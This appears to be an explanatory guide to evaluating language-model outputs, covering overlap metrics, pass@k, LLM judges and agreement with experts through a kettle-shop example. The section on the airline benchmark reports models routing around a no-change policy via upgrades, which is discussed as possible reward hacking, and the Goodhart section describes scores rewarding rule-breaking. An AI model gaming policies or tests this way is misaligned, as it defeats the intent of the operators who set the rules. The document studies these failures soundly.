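| Likeness to a reference | Share of the reference answer's words that the reply contains | 36 of 37 |
| The state of the world | The shop's records show a £35 refund to this customer | Pass |
| Customers' behaviour | The customer doesn't complain within a week | Probably a pass |

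Reply B does well on all four, but the simple search for "30 days" would catch it because it tests directly for the fault that matters.

### What code can check

Rigid text checks can make a model look far worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found that the grader was marking "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks were also ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

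Code can check the state of the world by looking at records instead of the agent's reply, because an agent can tell a customer that her refund has gone through without issuing it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has models act as customer service agents for a shop and an airline, while another model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much she could save with each of two options. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can otherwise vary.

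Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without doing the job properly. For example, it might process the return without getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. A check of this kind also has to cover things that should stay the same. In the kettle shop's case, it should detect whether the assistant also refunded the customer's toaster. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares several tests of agents, including AppWorld, which checks for unintended changes as well as completed tasks.

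Customцers' behaviour is closest to what the shop cares about, but it takes time to observe and is hard to interpret. The customer who received reply B will be happy with it until she tries to return something on day 45. Few customers send ratings or complaints, and Anthropic notes that these rarely explain what went wrong.

### Counting shared words

Likeness to a reference needs a closer look, because researchers relied on it for years. The basic calculation uses two fractions:

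precision = words the reply shares with the reference ÷ words in the reply

recall = words the reply shares with the reference ÷ words in the reference

A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both texts. Suppose the shop uses this 20-word reference:

> "We give refunds for 30 days, so I've approved yours. The money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days."

The two fractions correct for each other. The reply "30 days" would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1. A 200-word reply containing the whole reference would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1. A common way to combine them is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.18 for both bad replies.

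Changing "30" to "60" produces a reply that gives the wrong policy, but 19 of its 20 words still match the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. Reply A, which is correct, shares 10 of its 15 words with the reference, so its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.57.

BLEU, developed for translation, also counts runs of two, three and four words and penalises texts shorter than the reference. One wrong word breaks several runs, so the "60 days" reply drops to about 0.86 if punctuation doesn't count. But changing "arrive" to "come" gives exactly the same score, so BLEU penalises a harmless synonym as much as a false refund limit. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, emphasises recall more and has the same problem.

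Some newer metrics compare meaning. BERTScore represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and matches words with similar embeddings. It should therefore give more credit for "come". However, "30" and "60" appear in similar contexts, so the wrong limit would probably lower the reply's score very little.

### How well word overlap tracks people's judgements

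Researchers usually test a metric by having people score a set of texts and calculating how well the metric's scores correlate with the human scores. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that published correlations range from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to above 0.9 for metrics trained on human judgements of translations between widely used languages. These figures come from different tasks as well as different metrics, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

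Researchers knew about these weaknesses. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) recalls that by 2010 reviewers expected papers on translation to report BLEU and papers on summarisation to report ROUGE. Specialists in text generation, Reiter's own field, insisted on human evaluation and had evidence that the metrics were unreliable for their work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys 20 years of such criticism and finds that few of the proposed improvements came into wide use.

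Reiter argues that comparing an LLM's text with a human-written reference makes little sense when the LLM's text may be better. Yet overlap metrics such as BLEU remain common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used LLMs to extract information from conference papers and analysed 3,334 on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of those on translation reported BLEU. The researchers think that datasets with a single reference answer encourage the use of overlap metrics, and they recommend treating the scores as a secondary baseline for open-ended text.

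Overlap can still work well when good answers share a lot of wording. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on German legal cases, which students learn to answer by stating a rule, defining its terms, applying it to the facts and giving the result. On 15 new cases, ROUGE correlated with an LLM judge's rubric scores at 0.69, BLEU at 0.58, BERTScore at 0.48 and a simpler embedding metric at 0.28. The judge may have favoured answers that resembled the reference, so the researchers also compared overlap scores with human grades for 45 answers. METEOR, another overlap metric, correlated with those grades at about 0.72.

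Refund replies are also formulaic, so overlap might correlate quite well with the support manager's verdicts. But a correlation describes the whole set of replies, so if only one reply in 50 gives the wrong limit, a metric can miss that fault every time and still correlate highly.

### When practitioners confuse a quality with its metric

People often choose a metric without deciding what it should measure. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text generation and surveyed 61 for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*. When asked about quality, one interviewee cited perplexity and said they wanted a "generator that's good". They didn't say what a good generator does, so we can't tell whether perplexity was a suitable measure.

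In the survey, 85% said they always or often used automatic metrics, but only 50% agreed that the metrics were reliable. Many tried to compensate by using more metrics, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many as possible. One interviewee called this "just throw it all at the wall". But ten metrics that all count shared words will miss the same errors, such as a wrong refund limit.

Some respondents also used automatic metrics to decide which models people would judge. Of those who paid crowdworkers to judge outputs, 47% always or often did so only for models that had scored well on the metrics. This could eliminate a model that people would have preferred before anyone read its outputs.

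Most of the respondents were researchers, and Zhou and colleagues call their figures only indicative. But the habit seems to have continued since LLMs arrived. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues checked a sample of 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric included which quality it measured. The figure is a range because the two checkers disagreed.

### From "helpful" to a number

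*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how to break a vague aim into checks. For a support chatbot, "helpful" might mean that it responds within five seconds, gives the customer a next step and avoids jargon. "Accurate" might mean that the retrieved documents support every claim, dates and numbers match those documents, and the chatbot declines to answer when they don't contain enough information. Code can measure response time, but a person or an LLM judge has to assess clarity.

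The checks are easier to apply than the original words, but a fast reply in plain English can still be useless. The kettle shop should write down why each metric is supposed to indicate helpfulness. Its reasoning might run as follows:

1. A refund reply is helpful if the customer can complete the return without asking anything else.
2. Customers who can do this won't write again, so the shop can count how many write again within two weeks.
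3. Customers mostly write again because they don't know how to return the item, so before sending a reply the shop can check that it contains return instructions.
4. Code can find the instructions by searching for "label" or "bring it to the shop".

Each step could be wrong, and the shop can test each separately. The manager could test the first by asking some customers what they had wanted from the reply, and the second by contacting customers who never wrote back. If several had given up and kept a broken kettle, silence is a poor sign that the reply helped.

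For the third step, the shop could run an experiment that randomly assigns half its customers to get one version of the reply and the other half to get a version with clearer return instructions. If 12% of the first group write again and 5% of the second, the instructions probably help. If both figures are 12%, customers are writing about something else. For the last step, an employee could read 50 replies and check them against the code's results. The search might, for example, wrongly count "We can't send you a label" as an offer to send one.

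Editing a reply is a quick way to test the final metric. The score should move when the shop changes only the quality the metric is meant to measure, and stay the same when it changes only something irrelevant. Word overlap fails this test for accuracy because changing "30" to "60", which alters a fact, and "arrive" to "come", which keeps the meaning, both give a score of 0.95.

A connection that holds in testing can also fail with real customers. Reiter describes a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which LLMs handled health questions well when they received a written scenario or talked to a simulated user. They did much worse with real people, who often described their problems confusingly. The kettle shop should therefore be cautious about scores from simulated customers.

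### One success or success every time

The same model can handle a request well on one attempt and badly on the next, so a team usually runs each test several times. It then has to decide how to combine the results. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

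pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With a success rate of 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. With ten attempts, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is below 6%.

In practice a team has to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, Yao and colleagues use

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose the assistant succeeds on three of four attempts. There are six possible pairs of attempts. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%, and three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The team then averages each metric across tasks.

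The two metrics can favour different systems even when the systems have the same average success rate. Suppose the shop tests two assistants on four kinds of request. One always handles three kinds correctly and always fails the fourth, while the other succeeds 75% of the time on every kind.

| Assistant | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on three kinds, always wrong on one | 75% | 75% | 75% |
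| Right 75% of the time on every kind | 75% | 98% | 42% |

If the assistant writes three drafts and the manager picks one, the shop may prefer the second assistant, as long as she can recognise a correct draft. If the assistant sends its own replies, the first assistant is safer, because the shop can have a person answer the requests it always gets wrong. Pass@3 therefore fits a shop where "good" means that the manager can find a usable draft, and pass^3 fits one where it means that customers can depend on every reply.

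Real systems tend to be somewhere between these two assistants. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate on that task, and average the results. This gives 1 for the first assistant and 0.25 for the second. An assistant that failed every time would also get 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

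### The agent that changed the flight

Yao and colleagues designed their tasks so that each had only one correct outcome. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely completed for ambiguous instructions. This could catch problems that GPT-4 Turbo ran into, but a more capable model might try something that GPT-4 Turbo never tried and the designers didn't anticipate.

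That happened with τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one of its airline tasks, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the agent passes only if it refuses. But the policy also lets any passenger upgrade to a higher class, and lets passengers in higher classes change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used these rules to upgrade the customer and then change the flight, and it failed the test.

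Anthropic has described this solution in different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it insightful and legitimate, but acknowledges that in other contexts a clever route around a restriction might count as reward hacking, or gaming the rules. The model's system card, a technical report, says that such solutions conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The solution was better for the customer, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody changes them might well object to it.

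Correcting the test changed the comparison between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and several other faults, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. Anthropic advises against using the original tasks to compare models.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that ambiguities in the policy affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 32.1% of attempts at those seven and 64.5% of attempts at the rest, while the success rates of two weaker models were only about five percentage points lower on the seven. If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should probably have dropped least. Seven tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but GPT-5 often looked for workarounds that the test counted as mistakes.

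Even the designers of these tests have been inconsistent about which workarounds are acceptable. Yao and colleagues introduced the original τ-bench with an example in which the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and suggests cancelling and rebooking. Anthropic's system card lists that workaround as a loophole. Cao found that when the maintainers later revised the tasks, they allowed the upgrade route in one task and forbade it in another, without changing the policy.

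The kettle shop could easily have the same problem. Suppose it gives refunds for 30 days after purchase and exchanges for 60. On day 45, the assistant exchanges a customer's kettle for an identical one, then refunds the new kettle because she has only just received it. A test that expects no refund will fail the assistant, even though the assistant has broken no written rule. The shop should decide whether to allow this and add a sentence to the policy before editing the test. When Anthropic tried more explicit wording that ruled out every route to a changed flight, Opus 4.5 stopped looking for workarounds.

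### Where a metric is the best choice

A metric is the best specification when it directly measures what the team wants. The kettle shop wants the right refund in its records, a working link to the returns page and replies of at most 100 words. Code can check all three, and an expert's opinion would add little. Similarly, software teams can check whether a program works as they want by running its tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real programming problems, a solution has to make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

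Simple metrics also cost less. Commey estimates that evaluating a thousand outputs costs roughly a cent with exact matching, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge and more than $1,000 with human evaluators. The shop can therefore run simple metrics on all 500 of its daily replies, and again whenever somebody changes the assistant's instructions. Even a poor measure of quality, such as reply length, can give a useful warning, for example if the average reply drops from 60 words to 15 overnight.

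Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, but using it to check what an agent produced rather than the exact steps it took. If a customer service agent issues the correct refund, it usually doesn't matter whether it looked up the policy or the customer's order first. The sequence does matter when it is itself a requirement, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing her account.

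### When the metric becomes the target

Using a metric to improve a system can make the metric less reliable, an effect often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a shop's automated check passes refund replies that contain "30 days" because nearly all such replies give the correct refund limit. The developers then tell the assistant always to include the phrase. The assistant writes, "We give refunds up to 60 days after purchase, and the money will arrive within 30 days." This reply passes even though it gives the wrong limit.

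Nobody in this example set out to cheat. A milder form of the problem can happen without that instruction if the developers try 20 versions of the assistant and keep the one with the highest score. Some versions will score well because they are better, and others because they happen to suit the metric. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues warn that choosing systems by word overlap can reward them for imitating the reference's wording rather than for writing better answers.

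A metric is a particularly risky target if it covers only cases where a model should do something and omits cases where it shouldn't. Anthropic warns that testing only whether a model searches the web when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own tests therefore include questions the model should answer without searching. If every customer in the kettle shop's tests deserves a refund, an assistant that approves all requests will get full marks, so the shop needs to include customers who are outside the limit.

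Targets can also accidentally reward disobedience. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, models were instructed to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. A developer who used those tasks to choose a model would have selected for the wrong behaviour.

A change that improves one metric may damage a quality that another metric covers. Commey tested two small models with several versions of their instructions, on 30 cases for each of three kinds of task. Firmer formatting instructions helped both models extract information in a strict format. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's request, one model's answers met the content and citation requirements in only 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. The test was small and the models were old, but it shows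 why the kettle shop should run all its metrics after a change, including those it wasn't trying to improve.

The shop should also keep at least one measure that developers don't use to choose between versions. For example, they could choose versions by how many replies contain return instructions, and separately track how many customers write again. If the share of replies with instructions rises from 70% to 98% but the share of customers who write again stays at 12%, the assistant has learned to include the instructions without making them more useful.

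## Checking graders against experts

Code that counts words gets the same answer every time, but the kettle shop also uses an LLM judge to decide whether a reply states the policy correctly and is friendly enough. Before acting on those verdicts, the shop needs to know how often the support manager would agree with them. It can find out in six steps:

1. The manager passes or fails a random sample of replies that nobody used to write the criteria or as examples in the judge's prompt.
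2. The judge grades the same replies.
3. An employee counts how often they agree and how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.
4. The manager looks for the cause of each disagreement.
5. The shop changes the judge's prompt, the rubric or the manager's verdict, depending on the cause.
6. The manager and the revised judge both grade a fresh sample.

The shop can't skip the last step, because a prompt rewritten to fix mistakes on 14 replies will probably do better on those replies than on new ones.

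The manager should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which drew them towards agreeing with it. The manager should also mark each criterion separately, so that disagreements are easier to trace.

Some faults can be found without an expert. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) checked five judges for an AI dental hygiene coach for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that gave everything the same score. It also found that some of one model's answers had been cut short. Such checks save experts' time, but they can't show that a judge is accurate. No dental hygienist has yet graded the coach's answers.

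### One hundred replies

Suppose the manager and the judge each grade 100 replies.

| | Manager fails | Manager passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the manager give the same verdict, which is (14 + 72) ÷ 100, or 86%. That is only six points higher than the agreement of a judge that passes everything, which would match the manager 80% of the time and never catch a bad reply.

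Two other measures distinguish these judges: the share of bad replies each one catches and the share of good replies it passes. The shop's judge catches 14 of the 20 bad replies (70%) and passes 72 of the 80 good ones (90%). The judge that passes everything catches none of the bad replies and passes all of the good ones. Researchers call these measures sensitivity and specificity, but which is which depends on whether they treat a good or a bad output as the "positive" case.

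Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The manager fails 20% of replies and the judge fails 22%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of replies and both would pass 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, so chance agreement is 66.8%. They actually agree on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58, compared with zero for the judge that passes everything.

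Kappa still treats both kinds of mistake alike. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time, much like the shop's judge, but its mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers. It caught 97% of the answers that people considered wrong and passed only 85% of those they considered right, rejecting some correct answers because they lacked detail. A shop that mainly wants to stop bad replies would prefer that judge, even though its manager would have to overrule more rejections of good replies.

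Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every output passes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges checked research plans for ethical problems. The judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but kappa was below 0.25 because so few plans had such problems. It is therefore best to report the whole two-by-two table of verdicts.

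### How much 100 labels can show

The manager labelled 100 replies, but the 70% catch rate is based on only 20 of them. A simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two successes and two failures before applying the usual formula. That gives 16 catches out of 24, or 67%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 24), or 19 percentage points. The interval runs from roughly 48% to 86%, so the judge could be missing anywhere from about one in seven bad replies to about half.

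With 80 bad replies and the same catch rate, the interval would shrink to 59–79%. But the manager would have to read about 400 random replies to find 80 bad ones. She could add bad replies from old complaints, if they resemble the usual failures. But choosing replies because the judge failed them would inflate its measured catch rate.

A low catch rate can easily go unnoticed in a working product. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns people had identified. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

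### Correcting the judge's failure rate

The judge failed 22% of the replies and the manager 20%. The totals are close only because the judge's 8 false alarms nearly cancel its 6 misses. If the shop knows how often the judge makes each mistake, it can correct the total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

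The false alarm rate is the share of good replies that the judge fails, here 10%. The corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 20%.

The formula must give the right answer for these 100 replies, because its error rates come from them. It is more useful for later batches that the manager hasn't read. If the judge fails 16% of the next 1,000 replies, the corrected rate is (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60, or 10%. The true failure rate appears to have halved, although the judge's figure fell by only about a quarter.

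Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates as an example and show that the judge's raw failure rate is correct only when the true rate is 25%. The raw rate is too low when the true rate is above 25% and too high when it is below, so even a perfect assistant would appear to fail 10% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the interval around a corrected rate, which accounts for the error rates being estimates. For the batch of 1,000, the interval runs from 0% to about 21%, so the shop can't yet be confident that the assistant has improved. To measure a single batch, the shop would do better to skip the judge and have the manager grade 100 random replies from it. Finding 20 failures would put the true rate between about 13% and 29%. The correction becomes worthwhile when the shop has enough labels to measure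 the judge's error rates well and can reuse those rates for many batches.

The two approaches can also work together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, which starts from the expert's failure rate on a labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge's rate differs on a larger batch. If the judge failed 22% of the manager's 100 replies but 25% of the 1,000 they came from, the estimate would rise by about half the difference, from 20% to 21.5%.

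The correction can fail badly with a weak judge or too few labels. If the catch rate were 15% and the false alarm rate 10%, the formula would divide by 0.05, so each percentage point in the judge's figure would move the estimate by 20 points. In the catalogue study, one set of error rates depended on three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. When a judge flags no failures, as in the transaction study, the formula has nothing to correct, and only human review can reveal the true rate.

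Reusing error rates also assumes that the judge will make mistakes as often as before. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews, then used them to correct its results for pairs of human-written ones. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested. The shop's correction could go wrong if a new assistant makes subtler mistakes. If 10% of its replies are bad and the judge now catches only 40% of those, the judge will fail 13% of replies overall, and correcting that figure with the old error rates will give 5% instead of 10%.

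### How closely judges match experts

Researchers often compare how well a judge agrees with experts to how well the experts agree with each other, since the judge can't be expected to agree with them more than that. For PRBench, the test of legal and financial questions, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLM judges decide whether answers to 101 tasks met each rubric criterion. Macro F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

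| Grader compared with the experts | Average kappa | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Chen and colleagues found similar agreement between their judge and three legal experts on LexRubric, the Chinese legal test, with an average kappa of 0.589 and raw agreement of 79%. These judges are fairly good at applying detailed criteria that experts wrote.

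Matching experts is also easier when the experts are inconsistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research showing that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a person. If two of the shop's managers agreed on only 80% of replies, the judge that passes everything could match that figure. The shop should look separately at the replies on which the managers agree, because a disagreement with them there is more likely to be the judge's mistake.

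Graders can have similar overall agreement and still differ in strictness. In a December 2025 study, Goel and colleagues had three experts grade research plans for each of 100 machine learning goals. Three leading LLM judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts said a plan violated a rubric item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most said it satisfied the item.

The experts were lenient, usually accepting an item if the plan addressed it at all. The judges had instructions to reject an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. So the gap may reflect the instructions as much as the models, and it isn't obvious that the experts' standard was better.

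A strict judge can still be good at comparisons. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on only about 39% of rubric items, the lowest rate of the three judges, but it agreed with them 75% of the time on which of two plans was better, the highest rate. If the shop's judge is equally harsh on every version of the assistant, the shop can use it to choose between versions but shouldn't rely on the pass rate it gives.

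### Faulty judge or faulty criterion

The manager and the judge disagreed on 14 of the 100 replies. To find out why, the manager rereads each one alongside the rubric and the words that the judge quoted in support of its verdict, and a second manager grades it independently. They might find the following:

| Cause | Replies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passed two replies with a 60-day refund limit and overlooked return instructions in three others | 5 | Change the judge's prompt or model |
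| No criterion covered three condescending replies, and the rubric demanded return instructions from three customers who had already posted their items | 6 | Change the rubric |
| The manager missed a wrong refund limit | 1 | Correct her verdict |
| The managers disagreed about whether a curt reply was acceptable | 2 | Decide how much curtness to allow |

The simplest test is whether the judge followed the rubric as written. If it didn't, the problem is the judge. If it did and both managers still reject the verdict, a criterion is wrong or missing. In this example, a more expensive judge model could fix at most 5 of the 14 disagreements.

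Some kinds of criteria produce more disagreement than others. In tests of *Autorubric*, disagreement was 27.9% for criteria requiring critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. It was 36.7% for criteria with numerical thresholds, which ought to be easy, though that figure is based on only 30 verdicts.

After rewriting a criterion, a team should check it against experts again. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying disputed parts of a rubric without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people, so the judges' agreement did not show that the clarification had worked.

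A rubric can also have a gap even when the judge and the expert agree. Suppose they both prefer a curt reply with return instructions to a warm one without them, but the rubric doesn't specify which matters more. The judge has supplied its own priority, which might not suit the next pair. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this by telling judges to name a winner only if it did at least as well as the other output on all five criteria and better on one. In 577 cases, the judges chose a winner that this rule didn't support and kept the same choice when the order of the outputs was swapped. Every time, they chose the output that met more criteria, though the instructions had banned that tie-break. The shop can look for such gaps by asking the manager which criterion decided her choice and checking whether the rubric gives it that priority.

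### When experts disagree with each other

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 exam answers, all with the official grading rules and a model answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for scores and for more than two graders.

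On two of the three questions, alpha was 0.75 among the examiners and the same among three leading LLMs. On the third question, it was −0.34 among the examiners, worse than chance. The disagreement came from answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The grading rules didn't cover this omission.

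On these answers, 22 of the 26 LLMs scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently scored in the strict examiner's range. A team that chose its judge by agreement with the examiners' average would therefore adopt the majority's interpretation, probably without noticing the other one. The average would also be misleading, since scores of 7, 7 and 1 average 5, which no examiner gave.

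The pattern of disagreement helps identify its cause. If experts agree on most outputs but consistently disagree about one kind, as the Thai examiners did, the criterion probably has a gap. If one manager is a little stricter on everything, the two managers have different standards. If neither can reproduce her own verdicts a week later, both are grading inconsistently, and the shop needs clearer examples or more careful grading.

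The managers should first grade separately and then compare reasons, since discussion can clear up misreadings, as it probably did in TASTE. If both accept a new sentence for the rubric, they should add it and regrade the affected replies. If they understand each other and still want different things, whoever is responsible for customer service has to choose. The shop can then add the disputed reply to the judge's prompt as an example of that choice.

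Sometimes both views are reasonable and nobody needs to choose between them. The shop can then label these replies "disputed", have a person decide each case and leave them out of the judge's error rates. It should report how many it left out, because excluding the hard cases makes any judge look better. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the experts have already settled their disagreements, so the shop can't use it to decide which manager is right.

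### Which verdicts to doubt

Error rates describe a judge's work as a whole, but the manager also needs to know which of today's verdicts to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October, propose a risk score for each verdict that a panel of LLM judges reaches by majority vote. It needs no human labels and combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer.
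- Individual judges are uncertain, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses predict.
- The judges' preferences change when the answers swap places or the wording of the rubric changes.

Software converts each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1, by comparison with other items, and combines them:

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × (1 − z₃))

The panel had voted three to two for the wrong answer on one item. The item's percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794.

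Across five collections of test items, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 27% of the time on average, but only 14.7% of the time in the half with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing that half by a simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty gave an error rate of 17.4%. Keeping only the lowest-risk half reduced the error rate from 23% to 6% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 34% to 20% on people's preferences between chatbot answers.

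The third sign can expose mistakes on which every judge agrees. In one case, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but the risk score was 0.967 because their preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

The kettle shop can try a rough version with one judge by running it again with the criteria reordered and worded slightly more strictly. The manager then reads the replies whose verdicts change. She should also read a random sample of the others, because a judge that always misses condescension will miss it in both runs.

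### What to record and when to recheck

The shop can't repeat a check if it doesn't know exactly what it checked. LLJ Cards, the set of 45 questions by Chehbouni and colleagues, groups this information into five cards covering the context, the criteria, the trials of the judge, the final setup and the evaluation of its scores. For the shop, the most useful entries are the judge's exact model version and date of use, the full prompt, how code calculates the score, the manager's labels and any criteria that changed during testing. The cards also include questions about the prompts and models the team tried before choosing the final ones, since those may have scored best by chance.

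Chehbouni and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both random and difficult cases. The shop should count the two separately, since only the random cases can be used to estimate the judge's error rates on ordinary replies. They also ask when the team stopped revising. The shop could decide in advance to stop when the judge catches at least 90% of bad replies in a fresh sample and wrongly fails no more than 10% of good ones. If the judge never meets that standard, the manager will have to keep reading the replies herself.

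The shop should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model, the prompt, the rubric or the refund policy. It should also repeat it when it changes the assistant or when customers start writing about something new, because the judge may be worse at spotting unfamiliar mistakes. Companies that host models may update them without notice. The shop can check for this by having the judge regrade the same 100 saved replies every week, which takes none of the manager's time. If many verdicts change when the shop has changed nothing, the host has probably updated the judge's model.

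Saved replies can't reveal new kinds of failure, so the manager also needs to keep grading fresh ones. If she grades 25 random replies a week without seeing the judge's verdicts, she will have about 100 new labels a month. At a failure rate of 20%, only about 20 of those will be for bad replies, so the shop should pool several months of labels before concluding that the judge's catch rate has changed. Pooling works only if the judge, the rubric and the assistant stayed the same over those months.

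## Combining the methods in one evaluation

The kettle shop already has a rough combined evaluation, in which code counts words, an LLM judge grades replies and a manager rereads 25 of them a week. The shop still has to decide what to use each method for and what to do when their results conflict.

### What product teams do

Most teams put their combination together as they go along. The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2025 described ten activities:

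| Activity | Practitioners who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the product's field | 15 |
| Turning vague qualities into things to evaluate | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Trying the system informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Turning improvised methods into reusable tools | 11 |
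| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Writing down methods for later use | 6 |

Automated tests were the weakest part of the evaluations. One practitioner called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product, and only three used LLM judges. Nearly everyone collected user feedback, but it wasn't always informative. A practitioner in legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several possible mistakes the user found. Colleagues could also have trouble agreeing on what to measure. One team chose "groundedness", whether an answer rests on the customer's own documents, because people objected to it least.

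Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey, in which 182 people answered questions about LLMs. Manual effort in testing was a problem for 76.6% of respondents. Van der Maden and colleagues instead cite this figure as the share of teams' effort spent on manual testing, which is a much stronger claim. About half of respondents (50.6%) had used LLMs to grade subjective qualities, but only 33.8% had set up clear rubrics and scoring rules, so some teams were probably running LLM judges without a clear specification. Some also used LLM judges for tasks that code would have done better, such as checking the syntax of generated code.

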